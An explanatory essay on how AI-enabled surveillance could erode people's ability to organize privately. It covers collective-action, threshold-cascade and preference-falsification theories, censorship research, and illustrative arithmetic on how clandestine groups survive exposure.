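# Private coordination as a check on entrenched power under AI surveillance

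## The claim and the ideas behind it

Private coordination is the ability of people to find one another, talk, plan and commit to joint action without those in power observing them. Workers who arrange a strike in a back room depend on it, and so do army officers who agree among themselves not to fire on a crowd. Governments have long used informers and censors to hinder such coordination, and software that recognizes faces and reads messages now makes this cheaper.

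People disagree about what a society would lose along with this ability. In the strongest simple version of the worry, people who can organize out of a ruler's sight can threaten strikes, mass protest or defection. A ruler who knows this governs with more restraint than one who has nothing to fear, even in a country where nobody ever revolts. AI monitoring could leave people nowhere to organize unseen, which would remove that restraint. The loss might be permanent, because people who wanted the restraint back could no longer organize to get it.

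The argument has five links, and each can be true or false:

1. **Opposition needs some organizing out of sight.** People who plan everything in view of the police risk arrest before they are numerous enough to matter. This would be false if open rallies, public appeals or sudden shared anger could do the same work.
2. **Organized opposition can impose costs on rulers.** Its members have leverage, meaning things they can withhold, such as labour, taxes, votes or obedience. This would be false of a ruler who needed none of them.
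3. **The prospect of those costs restrains rulers.** A government that foresees a strike drops the wage cut. This would be false if governments that foresaw a strike simply hired more police.
4. **AI monitoring can remove the privacy that organizing needs.** This would be false if people kept finding channels that the monitoring missed, or if it raised too many false alarms for anyone to act on.
5. **The removal could become permanent.** This would be false if regimes that watched everyone still fell to foreign armies, to quarrels among their leaders or to a botched succession.

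The whole argument is less likely to hold than any one of its five steps. If each step had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance that all five held would be about 33% (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). But part of the argument can hold even if the rest fails. If every step held except permanence, unchecked rule would last a long time before ending, which is still a grave harm. A step can also be partly true. For example, monitoring that caught half of all organizers would weaken the restraint on a ruler without removing it.

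### Why people who agree still fail to act

Shared discontent does not turn into joint action by itself. One reason is the collective action problem, in which each person gains from a joint effort whether or not they take part, but taking part is a burden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, which uses the term more broadly, traces the idea to David Hume. In his example, two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share because each sees that the project fails if he drops out, but a thousand neighbours cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work and expense to the others.

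The economist Mancur Olson wrote the first book-length study of the problem, *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson argued that social theorists are wrong to assume that a group will act on its members' shared interests. Acting together gets harder as a group grows, so a small, tightly knit minority can often get its way against a large, loosely connected majority. Olson's remedy was to attach private benefits to taking part, as when a trade union offers its members cheaper insurance.

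Suppose that a change of government is worth *b* to a citizen, that joining a protest raises the chance of that change by *p*, and that joining brings an expected harm *c* from lost wages, injury or prison. A citizen who thinks only of personal advantage joins if *p* × *b* is greater than *c*. In a country of millions, *p* is close to zero, so most such citizens would stay at home even if nobody were watching, and privacy therefore doesn't cure free riding. Surveillance deters them further by raising *c*, because the police can more easily punish a protester they can identify. But people also care about the good opinion of others, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this motive is stronger in small groups than in large ones. A small circle whose members can see one another's efforts, while the ruler cannot, is therefore a promising place for resistance to start.

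The other reason people fail to act is that they don't know what others know. In *Rational Ritual*, the political scientist Michael Chwe (2001) imagines two co-workers standing apart on a packed bus home. An acquaintance on the pavement shouts to both of them to come for a drink, and each wants to get off only if the other does. If each hears the shout but cannot tell whether the other heard it, both may stay on. They may stay on even if one sees the other look up, because the one who looked up may not realize that anybody noticed. Eye contact solves the problem, because then each knows that the other has heard, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. A fact with this property is called common knowledge.

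In a case like this, everyone would gladly take part if enough others did. They hold back because they lack assurance that others will, not because they want to free ride. In a later article, *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge* (2015), Chwe describes millions of people who would each join a march if a million others marched. Everyone marching and everyone staying at home are both stable outcomes. When people conceal their real opinions in public, which scholars call preference falsification, everyone staying at home becomes more likely.

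There is dispute over whether free riding or a lack of assurance is the bigger obstacle to opposition. If people stay home mainly because of free riding, gaining or losing secure ways to talk changes little. If they stay home mainly because they can't be sure others will join them, whoever controls communication strongly influences whether opposition forms at all.

Chwe gives a political example that partly supports the argument and partly counts against it. Egypt held the price of a loaf of bread constant for nearly thirty years, and when Anwar el-Sadat tried to raise it in 1977, major riots followed. The government later shrank the loaves gradually and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. Each buyer could notice a smaller loaf without knowing how many others had noticed. It looks like fear restrained the government, but only to a limited extent, since Egyptians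 still got less bread for their money. And a price rise that everyone learned of at once triggered the 1977 riots, which suggests that some unrest needs little hidden preparation.

Private coordination requires both common knowledge and secrecy, which are hard to combine. The members of a group must know that they all know the plan, and the ruler must not know it. This is possible for a handful of people but not for a crowd of a million, so the claim that opposition needs hidden organizing is most plausible for the early stages, when a few people draw up demands, choose a date and decide who will go first.

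### Contents and contacts

Surveillance can target the content of communications or their metadata, which includes who contacted whom, when and where. A postal clerk who copies the names and addresses from envelopes without opening them learns no plans, but after a few months has a map of who knows whom. For an organizer, that map can be as dangerous as an opened letter, because it points to the people who hold a group together.

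Groups find it hard to avoid leaving such a map. Chwe compares an email that shows every recipient's address with one that hides them. The open list is less private, but people still prefer it for invitations because guests want to see who else is coming. A similar list would help members of a group trust one another, but police who obtained it would learn their names.

Governments and companies have used computers for decades to collect data on people's contacts, locations and purchases. In *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (July 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney, who wrote a book on surveillance and conformity, argue that AI can also examine the contents of communications and answer complicated questions about a person's movements. Human analysts used to do that work, and their number limited how many people a state could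 follow closely.

### Practical barriers and legal rights

That kind of limit on power is a structural check, meaning that it comes from how a society is arranged and does not depend on the ruler's goodwill. A legal right, by contrast, is a rule that works only as long as officials obey it or courts can make them.

In *United States v. Jones*, a case about a tracking device that police had attached to a suspect's vehicle, US Supreme Court justice Samuel Alito (2012) wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". He pointed out that watching one car around the clock for four weeks would once have taken a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, so police would have done it only in an unusually important investigation. A cheap satellite tracker removed that obstacle without any change in the law.

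In *Structural Rights in Privacy*, the legal scholar Harry Surden (2007) had already named such obstacles latent structural constraints, meaning practical barriers that happen to make some conduct too difficult to carry out widely. Societies come to rely on them much as they rely on law, often without noticing, so nobody thinks to write a law to replace them. New technology can then remove them suddenly, sometimes by accident, even though a ruler could not remove them by decree.

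Laws do not reliably fill the gap. Alston and Carugati, in *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity*, a 2026 conference paper, distinguish the privacy a state formally promises from what they call opacity, the degree to which people actually go unseen. They describe a ratchet in which each new technology lets the state see more, while legal corrections arrive late, apply only to the future and leave the data already gathered in place. Barez, Friend and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, give the example of live facial recognition at protests in Britain and Australia, which courts reviewed months after police began using it.

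The ratchet also harms the state, which is a reason to doubt that more surveillance always makes a ruler safer. Alston and Carugati argue that people who expect monitoring withdraw from associations and public life, and that heavy surveillance erodes the trust and voluntary cooperation governments rely on.

### Coordination, privacy and free speech

Private coordination differs from individual privacy and free speech, the usual subjects of debates about surveillance. Individual privacy protects a person's home, body, finances and thoughts from unwanted observation. A state could leave all of these alone and still record every meeting of more than three people, so its citizens would have individual privacy but no privacy as a group. Conversely, villagers who all know each other's business have little individual privacy, but they may still hide a great deal from a distant tax collector.

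A government can allow free speech, the freedom to state opinions openly, and still break up any attempt to act on those opinions. People can also plot in private where every newspaper is censored. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, concluded that China was close to the first pattern. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* (2013) quotes their summary that the Chinese people are "individually free but collectively in chains". The researchers downloaded millions of posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could reach them, and then checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. Posts that savagely criticized the state and its leaders were no more likely than other posts to disappear. Censors targeted posts that represented or might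 spur collective action outside the state's control, including posts that supported the government.

Other researchers think this is too simple. According to a summary by Lantern, a 2015 study by Knockel and colleagues found that the lists of banned words on four Chinese video platforms covered criticism of the government as well as collective action. *Dilemma of Criticism*, a study of media censorship in China, cites work holding that the Communist Party bans news that directly threatens its legitimacy. The findings may conflict partly because King and colleagues studied posts that censors removed by hand, not automatic keyword blocking. Their findings still show that a censor can treat talk and organizing differently, even if China has never tolerated criticism as freely as their summary suggests.

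### Who makes the argument, and who doubts it

The final idea in the chain is entrenched power. Power is entrenched when the people under it can no longer remove those who hold it or make them change course. For example, the chair of a sports club normally has to step down after losing a vote, but a chair who alone decides which members may attend the meeting can avoid losing by keeping opponents out.

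*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address global problems, comes closest to making the whole argument. It warns that surveillance technology "could make it impossible to organise resistance" and so help a regime last for centuries or longer. However, it estimates the chance of that outcome at only about 0.3% over roughly the next century. It also lists internal resistance as just one of three forces that have ended totalitarian regimes, along with foreign enemies and the problem of succession, so a ruler who stamped out all private organizing would still face the other two.

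In a companion article, 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar (2025) argues that if AI took over all economic and military work, strikes and uprisings would lose their power because people would have no valuable labour to withhold and no force to exert. On this account, the check on rulers could fail for lack of leverage even if people could still coordinate privately.

Others defend only part of the chain. Schneier and Penney worry about chilling effects, the tendency of people who feel watched to censor themselves. They fear most for the experiments in living that, in their view, made same-sex relationships and marijuana acceptable, so their concern is more with social change than with organized groups restraining a ruler. Barez and colleagues argue that AI surveillance bypasses legal safeguards even in fairly liberal democracies, and they want researchers to build tools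 that citizens can use to protect themselves. They concede that determined authorities could outlaw the tools or force people to hand over data.

Political scientists dispute several links in the argument, including the assumption that rulers have most to fear from protest. King and colleagues cite scholars who think authoritarian governments may welcome small protests over narrow grievances, because the protests show officials which communities are discontented and let them respond. A ruler who prevented all organizing would lose this information, unless officials could get it more easily through surveillance.

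## How hidden discontent turns into mass protest

Whether opposition needs to organize in private depends on how a protest grows from its first few people. Since the 1970s, sociologists, economists and political scientists have studied this growth with simple models in which people decide whether to act based on how many others already have. In these models, whether a protest grows depends as much on what people can see of one another as on what they want.

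### A crowd of one hundred

The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the standard account of how protests grow in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Each person has a threshold, the number of others they must see taking part before they join. At that number, the benefits of joining, as they see it, begin to outweigh the drawbacks. A rioter is less likely to be arrested in a large crowd than in a small one, so cautious people wait for a large crowd. A few people, whom Granovetter calls instigators, have a threshold of zero and will act alone.

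Granovetter imagines 100 people milling about in a square. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, then the person with a threshold of 2, and the cascade continues until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, nobody joins the instigator and the riot ends with one broken window. The two crowds differ by only one person, but newspapers would report the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens.

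The same reasoning works for any mix of thresholds. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and let *r*(*t*) be the share who have joined by step *t*. Then:

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

If 60% of people have joined, and 70% have thresholds of 60% or lower, 70% will have joined at the next step. Growth stops when the share who have joined, *r*, equals the share whose thresholds are at or below it, *F*(*r*), because everyone the present crowd could draw in has already joined.

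Small differences also matter in less artificial crowds. Granovetter imagined 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve around an average of 25. When the thresholds lay fairly close together, about six people rioted. When he spread them slightly further apart, past a standard deviation of about 12.2, nearly all 100 did. He also considered crowds of 100 formed by chance in a city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99%. About 37% of these crowds would contain no instigator, and another 14% would contain one instigator but nobody ready to follow. About half of the crowds would therefore produce at most one rioter, while others from the same city might riot en masse, so a quiet city may be just as discontented as a rioting one.

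Real crowds may be less fragile than those in the threshold model. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that adding a little randomness to individual behavior in the model makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in who is present. A likely reason is that people who sometimes act before reaching their threshold can replace a missing participant whose action would have led others to join.

### Why a hated government can look secure

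Granovetter took people's wishes as given and asked how they add up. The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, asked why those wishes stay hidden, and he later used his answer to explain the East European revolutions of 1989. In his model each person weighs the rewards of saying what is safe against the discomfort of preference falsification:

*V*(*y*|*x*) = *R*(*y*) + *N*(*y*|*x*)

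- *x* is the person's private preference, the position they would take in a secret ballot. It runs from 0, full support for the government, to 1, full support for the opposition.
- *y* is the preference they state in public, on the same scale.
- *R*(*y*) is reputational utility, which is what a person gains or loses because others know them as a supporter of *y*. It covers friendship and jobs as well as prison, and a side offers more of it as more people publicly support that side.
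- *N*(*y*|*x*) is the satisfaction of integrity. It is greatest when *y* equals *x*, and it shrinks as the two move apart.
- *V*(*y*|*x*) is the total, and the person states whichever *y* makes it largest.

Kuran leaves out what a person would gain from a new government, because one person's public stance has almost no effect on who governs. In effect, he assumes that everyone is a free rider, yet revolutions still happen in his model.

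Suppose a clerk privately detests the government. Praising it brings her 6 units of reputational utility, and opposing it brings 1. Honesty brings her 4 units of integrity, and lying brings 1. She praises the government because praise gives her a total of 6 + 1 = 7, while opposition gives her 1 + 4 = 5. Then some of her colleagues defect, and the reputational utility of praise falls to 4 while that of opposition rises to 3. Praise now gives her 4 + 1 = 5, and opposition gives her 3 + 4 = 7. She changes sides in public without changing her mind, and her switch makes opposition a little safer for others. People who dislike the government less than she does need to see a larger opposition before they switch, so each person has a threshold much like those in Granovetter's model.

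Discontent can build up for years in this way without any outward sign. Kuran compares two societies in which nobody publicly opposes the government. In the first, the opposition would grow by itself only once people believed that more than half the population had joined it, and it would stop growing at 80%. In the second, everyone would eventually join once people believed that slightly more than 20% had. (Kuran weights people by influence, so a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region.) He measures what he calls revolutionary potential by subtracting the share that people must believe has joined from the share that would eventually join. The result is 0.3 for the first society and 0.8 for the second.

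Kuran's historical examples fit this picture. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran went into exile, a CIA study judged his position to be very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from abroad, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Most politically important Iranians had rushed to join the Shah's new party a few years earlier. Many of them resented having to join, but this became known only after the revolution.

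Kuran's cases differ in how the first crowds came together. Khomeini organized strikes and demonstrations to convince people that the Shah was finished, and he urged his followers not to fire on soldiers, whom he hoped to win over. In Petrograd in February 1917, the crowds formed largely by chance. A lockout of 20,000 workers, a Women's Day march and rumours of a food shortage filled the streets on the same day, and hundreds of off-duty soldiers were also out looking for a distraction. No tightly organized leadership directed the uprising, and the monarchy fell within four days. So a cascade can start from a chance gathering, without a secret plan, if discontent is widespread and the troops are unreliable.

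### What people learn from a crowd

In Kuran's model, a growing crowd makes opposition more rewarding. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann argues in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994) that a larger crowd also changes what people believe about the government. A citizen mistreated by officials can't tell whether this was bad luck or normal practice. When many others march, the citizen learns that it was normal. Lohmann interprets the Monday demonstrations that began in Leipzig in 1989 as a cascade of this kind, which made public what people had known only from their own lives.

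Who marches matters as well as how many. According to *Information Cascades and the Iranian Protests*, a 2009 post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, extremists would probably turn out whatever they had experienced, so others learn almost nothing from their presence. Moderates march only if they have had bad experiences themselves, so their turnout is evidence for people who are still undecided. On this reasoning, a thousand shopkeepers in the street may damage a government more than a thousand known radicals.

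Expectations can also decide whether a regime falls, even when nobody's wishes or costs change. Lohmann (1997), in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, works through a case of ten people, at least three of whom must revolt to bring down a regime. Each knows her own cost of taking part, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and the value of a new regime. She joins if the chance that she will tip the balance, multiplied by that value, is greater than her cost. If everyone expects everyone else to stay at home, they all do. But expecting each person to take part with a probability of about 4%, or of about 28%, is also self-fulfilling. The regime would fall about 0.5% of the time in the first case and about 57% of the time in the second. Lohmann concedes that theories of this type have trouble explaining crowds of hundreds of thousands, in which one person is very unlikely to tip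 the balance.

People therefore need to know what others expect, and Chwe shows that the pattern of their friendships affects whether they can find out. For example, four people might each be willing to act only if at least three of the four do, themselves included. If their friendships form a square, each person talks only to two neighbours. Each learns that three people are willing, counting themselves, but doesn't know whether either neighbour has learned the same, because the neighbour's other friend is a stranger, so nobody acts. If three of them instead form a triangle and the fourth talks to only one of the three, there are still four friendships, but the three in the triangle act because each knows that the other two have also heard from each other.

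Close-knit circles are therefore good at starting joint action, even though news spreads faster through loose acquaintances. Chwe cites research on volunteers for the 1964 Freedom Summer, a civil rights campaign in Mississippi. Potential volunteers were more likely to take part if they had a close friend among the others, but having only an acquaintance among them made no difference. But a movement that stays inside such circles may fail to grow. Centola (2013) cites studies in which weak ties helped cooperation spread, and groups whose members were too alike did worse because they knew too few people unlike themselves.

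### Ten people and a private agreement

An example with a smaller crowd than Granovetter's shows what private contact adds. Ten people have thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. If the person with a threshold of 0 goes out alone, nobody joins, because everyone else needs to see at least two protesters first.

Suppose instead that this person and one of the two people with a threshold of 2 privately agree to protest together. The other person with a threshold of 2 sees two protesters and joins, which makes three. The person with a threshold of 3 joins next, and each arrival brings the crowd up to the next person's threshold until all ten are protesting.

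The second person wants two companions, and the agreement promises only one. Trust might be enough to persuade them, since Granovetter allows that friends may count for more than strangers. In his example, a man with a threshold of 50% is in a crowd of 100, of whom 48 have rioted. He knows 20 people in the crowd, and 15 of them have joined. If each friend counts twice, he sees 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. By the same arithmetic, one trusted friend could satisfy a threshold of 2. Alternatively, the three boldest people could all meet beforehand. Each of the two with a threshold of 2 could then count on two companions, and the group would resemble the triangle in Chwe's example. In *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action*, Chwe (1996) argues that such cliques create the common knowledge that joint action needs, and that models like Granovetter's overstate the fragility of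 joint action.

Friendship can also stop a riot, because friends who stay at home count double too. When Granovetter and his co-workers simulated friendships in the crowd of 100 that had no one with a threshold of 1, riots rarely grew beyond five or ten people. In the crowd with an unbroken chain of thresholds, where 100 strangers would all have rioted, adding friendships most often left a single rioter. So even in the model, a private agreement does not guarantee a mass protest.

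Secrecy matters mainly at the start of a protest, when the participants are too few to protect one another. Once the crowd is in the street, it no longer needs secrecy, and it has to be visible to recruit more people. The person with a threshold of 9 needs only to see the crowd in the square. *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* (Chwe, 2000) divides participants into stages, from initial adopters through followers to late adopters. Communication helps by informing each stage about the earlier ones and by creating common knowledge within each stage. An open square does both for latecomers. The initial adopters have no earlier crowd to watch, so they have to create common knowledge among themselves, and under a repressive government they have to do it privately.

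### Where monitoring enters

Monitoring can stop a cascade by raising thresholds. A camera that identifies faces makes a crowd less safe, because the police can arrest its members one by one after they have gone home. If everyone in the group of ten needed one more companion than before, their thresholds would be 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The pair could still appear together, but the next person would now wait for a third protester. Adding that person to the agreement, and then the next boldest, would not start a cascade either, because the group would always be one short of the next threshold. Not everyone responds the same way, though. Granovetter notes that the arrival of police makes a riot riskier to join but may make it more attractive to people with strong political convictions.

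Fear can also end a conversation before anyone agrees to anything. *The Informational Dynamics of Regime Change* uses a computer simulation to model the period before an uprising. In the simulation, people try to find out how common discontent is without exposing themselves. They raise the subject with a stranger only if an uprising seems likely enough to justify the risk, and the stranger may lie. If informers or surveillance software made asking more dangerous, fewer people would ask.

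Reducing private political talk may not always help a ruler. Jackson (2016) finds that a population may revolt if its members know either very little or a lot about one another's wishes, but that revolt can become impossible if each person knows the views of only a few others. Monitoring that confines political talk to a few trusted friends might therefore protect a government better than monitoring that silences everyone.

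Police who can identify the first movers don't need to frighten anyone else. If they arrest the pair on the morning of the protest, the lowest threshold among the other eight people is 2, so nobody joins. Those eight are as discontented as before, and all of them would have joined if the pair had gone ahead. Two arrests take little effort, but the police have to know whom to arrest, and they can learn that only by discovering a private agreement. Macy and Evtushenko's result suggests that the arrests would be less effective in a real population, where someone else may act unexpectedly and restart the chain.

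Monitoring may also leave the ruler better informed than the citizens. In the revolutions that Kuran describes, preference falsification fooled the rulers as well as the public. A government that could read private messages might discover how many people were only pretending to support it, while the citizens still didn't know. Kuran argues that governments fall partly because they cannot change course fast enough once their support collapses. Early warning would give them time to make concessions or arrests, if their officials passed on what they found.

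Chwe finds the same imbalance in the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which guards in a central tower watch every cell without being seen. Hiding the guards makes each prisoner feel watched, and it also makes it harder for prisoners to act together. If they could all see into the tower, they would at once have common knowledge that a guard was asleep or overpowered, and they might riot.

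The economist Chris Edmond (2011), in *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change*, points out that cascade models treat the regime as essentially passive. In his own model, a regime knows how strong it is and can spend resources to look stronger, while citizens have only rough information. A large supply of news then helps the regime, because citizens cannot tell how much of it to discount. More reliable news reduces the regime's chances of survival in the same circumstances. Edmond adds that propaganda would have no effect if citizens could pool everything they had separately heard. He models propaganda and not surveillance, but his result implies that private conversation, besides helping people plan, lets them check a government's claims of strength against what others have seen.

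### Objections to cascade models

Cascade models became a popular explanation of the Arab Spring, the uprisings that spread from Tunisia after December 2010, and of social media's part in it. In *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012), the writer Tom Slee objects that a model made of individuals in a network can include messages and thresholds but almost nothing about organizations, shared identity or the difficulty of building trust. He thinks modellers neglect these because they are hard to express in such a model, and that nobody has shown they are unimportant.

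The Freedom Summer research lends Slee some support. When the researchers took account of membership in organizations such as religious and civil rights groups, close friendships no longer helped to predict who took part. Chwe suggests that friendship and membership may both be signs of belonging to a group whose members all know that the others are willing to take part. Lohmann, however, cites data from Italy and West Germany showing that total protests and unorganized protests peaked at the same time. Both findings can be true if organizations matter most before a wave of protest and least at its height. Some modellers had already included organizations. Bueno de Mesquita (2010) includes a vanguard, an organized group whose violence gives everyone else information and so affects how many people mobilize.

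Slee's other main objection is that observers can diagnose preference falsification only after an uprising. Beforehand, people hiding their anger look the same as contented people, so the theory can explain almost any surprise. Granovetter admitted a similar weakness in his own model. Researchers usually infer thresholds from the order in which people joined, a procedure he called "tautological". Asking people afterwards doesn't solve the problem. Kuran notes that after a revolution people exaggerate how early they turned against the old government, and Lohmann warns that successful protesters' answers are open to enormous hindsight bias.

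Private preferences are hard to measure in advance, partly for practical reasons. Kuran defines a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot, which researchers could in principle measure. East Germany's Central Institute for Youth Research used written polls designed to guarantee anonymity, although Lohmann notes that the samples were not representative by Western standards. But an anonymous poll under a repressive government works only if people believe it is anonymous, and monitoring makes that harder to believe.

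Direct tests of thresholds are rare. In a review of formal models of collective action, Oliver found that only the very simplest models of individual decisions had faced anything like an empirical test. Granovetter reports one test by David Dozier, who had data on when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to estimate how a woman's characteristics related to her threshold, then predicted the outcome in the other five. His predictions were far better than those of ordinary statistical methods when the characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, but worse when they explained less than half. Granovetter cautioned that researchers could not have measured some of the characteristics beforehand. Adopting contraception is also less dangerous than defying the police, so the test offers only weak support for using the model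 to predict revolts.

Slee also doubts that people are safer in large crowds. Tiananmen Square did not become safer as more people gathered there, because a government that can ignore a small protest cannot ignore a huge one. Granovetter had allowed for a cautious person who joins a riot once half the crowd has joined but leaves once 90% have, for fear of reprisals. Slee suggests that people may join large protests because they matter more. If so, people would still wait for others to join, but a camera that identified them would discourage them less than if they were joining for safety.

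Many people also need more than the sight of a crowd. In *The Missing Link in the Diffusion of Protest*, Walgrave and Wouters (2014) note that earlier research found that an invitation from someone they know is a key influence on whether people take part. Their own study of more than 7,000 participants in 48 European demonstrations looks at who does the inviting. Such invitations go out before anyone reaches the square, and a government that monitors messages could intercept them. Secrecy would then matter for longer, and to far more people, than in the example of the ten.

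## What organizing out of sight makes possible

Organizers may spend months preparing a protest before they send out invitations. If a city's bus drivers want to strike against a wage cut in a country where strikes are illegal, a few of them first have to find colleagues who feel the same way, work out who can keep a secret, collect money for strikers' families, agree on a date and decide what to do if the police make arrests.

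Observation damages some of these steps more than others. Finding members is among the most exposed, because a driver takes a risk just by asking a colleague about striking, and the colleague who listens becomes a suspect too. The group might test a newcomer's loyalty by handing over some leaflets and waiting to see whether the police turn up, but police who know about the test will stay away, and their informer will pass. The drivers can disguise a strike fund as a collection for sick colleagues, but a list of donors would give the police a list of suspects. The strike date cannot stay secret for long, since every driver must eventually know it, and a group that is sure of its numbers can announce it. Some preparation for arrests, such as finding a lawyer, can also happen openly. But a plan for who takes over from jailed leaders is useless once the police have the names, because they can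 arrest the replacements on the same night.

The files of the Guatemalan National Police offer unusually direct evidence about clandestine organizing, and the police never expected them to become public. *Political Repression and the Destruction of Dissident Organizations* (Sullivan, 2016) examines records from 1975 to 1985, during the country's civil war. Dissent fell significantly when the police repressed clandestine work such as meetings, training and fundraising, but escalated when they repressed protests already under way. A companion study, *Undermining Resistance* (Sullivan, 2016), found that the police watched for clandestine organizing to anticipate new challengers, and aimed this early repression at groups with radical demands.

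These findings may not carry over to milder forms of surveillance. The repression recorded in the files included kidnapping and murder, so terror may have destroyed groups that could have survived the loss of secrecy alone. Sullivan also counted arms purchases and combat training as preparation, along with leafleting and secret meetings. Cause and effect are hard to separate because the police chose whom to repress. Sullivan tried to address this with reports from human rights groups, which changed how the police behaved but probably had little direct effect on dissidents. The results held, although the reports did not reliably separate repression of preparations from repression of protests.

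Arrests and killings don't always end a movement. *After the Massacre* (2006), a study of 31 brutal acts of repression, found that the leaders usually survived or their movements replaced them immediately, and that protest could then resume. Sullivan (2017) found that ordinary members who had personally experienced repression became more likely to take part afterwards, while those in the same organization who had escaped it withdrew.

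### Places where people can speak

The drivers may have complained to one another for years before anyone suggests a strike. The political scientist James Scott called such talk a hidden transcript, meaning what subordinates say when the powerful cannot hear them. The public transcript is what they say to their superiors' faces. In a passage quoted in *Thought Provokers* from his 1990 book on the subject, Scott wrote that "the more menacing the power, the thicker the mask". He also described the places where people say aloud the retorts they had held back.

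The clerk in Kuran's model cannot tell who shares her opinion of the government. The subordinates Scott describes hide their opinions from the powerful but share them with people they trust, so some discontent is already common knowledge within small circles. In The Conversation's interview *When the revolution becomes the state it becomes my enemy again*, Scott said people reveal who they are only gradually, as trust grows.

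Sociologists use the term "free spaces" for settings sheltered from the powerful. A canteen, a congregation or a football club can be one because people there have an innocent reason to keep meeting, as East Germans did in churches before 1989. Years of ordinary contact also show them who is reliable, so they can skip some of the risky tests that strangers would need. If a bus company put microphones in its drivers' canteen, the drivers would lose a place to plan and might never discover that enough of them wanted to strike.

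Some resistance needs no planning. Workers can drag their feet, pretend to misunderstand orders or pilfer from the stores. According to *Theorizing Everyday Resistance and Political Transformation*, in American Anthropologist, Scott thought that such everyday resistance rests on tacit cooperation and a shared culture. Anyone monitoring the workers would find no meeting to break up and no leader to arrest. Drivers who all work slowly in response to a wage cut may cost the company money, but without organizing they cannot easily demand that it withdraw the cut by Friday, or promise to resume normal work if it does.

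### How the risk of discovery adds up

A small weekly risk becomes a large one when many people run it for months. Suppose that the police have a probability *p* of exposing any one member in a given week, and that a single exposure destroys the group. A group of *n* members then survives for *t* weeks with probability:

*S* = (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*)

For ten members, the results are:

| Weekly chance of exposing each member | Chance that the group survives 26 weeks | Time until its chance of survival falls to 50% |
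|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 88% | 139 weeks |
| 0.5% | 27% | 14 weeks |
| 5% | about two in a million | 9 days |

These values of *p* are illustrative and do not describe any actual police force. At 0.05%, most groups of ten could prepare for half a year, while at 5% almost none could.

The number of members and the number of weeks count equally in the formula, so twenty people planning for 13 weeks run the same risk as ten people planning for 26. A closely watched group can therefore lower its risk by planning faster. Even if the risk is 5% per member per week, ten people who need only one week have about a 60% chance of getting through it.

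The formula assumes that exposures are independent, so that one member's exposure in one week doesn't affect anyone else's risk or the risk in later weeks. That is rarely true. An informer at a meeting exposes everyone there at once. If the police always discovered either all ten members or none, a weekly risk of 0.5% would leave the group an 88% chance of lasting 26 weeks, because it would face one risk a week instead of ten. But if police who only suspect one driver start watching that driver's friends, the friends' risk rises and the formula overestimates the group's chance of lasting.

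Groups also differ in how careful they are. If half of all groups faced a weekly risk of 0.05% per member and the other half 0.95%, the average would still be 0.5%, but about 48% of groups would last 26 weeks, compared with 27% if every group faced the average risk. Most of the survivors would be careful groups. Police who could watch careful and careless groups equally well would remove this advantage.

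### Splitting into cells

A group can limit the damage from an arrest by splitting into cells, small units whose members know few people outside their own. Violent groups use the same method. Suppose that the ten drivers form two cells of five, that each member again faces a weekly risk of 0.5%, and that the police cannot trace one cell from the other. Each cell has a 52% chance of lasting 26 weeks, and there is a 77% chance that at least one does. As a single group, the drivers had a 27% chance of lasting that long.

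Each driver is as likely as before to attract police attention. The chance that both cells survive is still 27%, so splitting up helps only if five drivers are enough to carry on.

Cells also slow a group down. Ten people who all know one another can talk directly, but if they split into two cells with a single go-between, every proposal, objection and change of date between the cells has to pass through that person. If this stretched the planning from 26 weeks to 39, the chance that at least one cell survived would fall from 77% to 61%, and the chance that both did would fall from 27% to 14%.

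Like the friends in Chwe's square, members of one cell cannot be sure that the other cell is committed, so secrecy between cells leaves the group without some of the common knowledge it needs. The secrecy may also fail to protect the cells from police who collect metadata, since phone records could reveal the go-between even if nobody talks.

### The case for working openly

Gene Sharp, a leading theorist of nonviolent resistance, thought movements should avoid secrecy where they can. The Albert Einstein Institution's *How Nonviolent Struggle Works*, which sets out his ideas, warns that secrecy comes from fear and makes it worse, whereas nonviolent resistance depends on overcoming fear. Secrecy also keeps a movement small and makes violence more tempting. Openness can even protect people, because police who have notice of a march are less likely to panic, and soldiers who expect a peaceful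 crowd may be more willing to disobey orders.

Sharp's example is the Indian independence movement. Jawaharlal Nehru, later India's prime minister, recalled that its members announced their views openly and expected prison to help their cause. He found the spies who followed them rather pitiable, because there was nothing secret to find. If every movement could work this way, monitoring would matter much less, though the police could still use it to find and arrest people.

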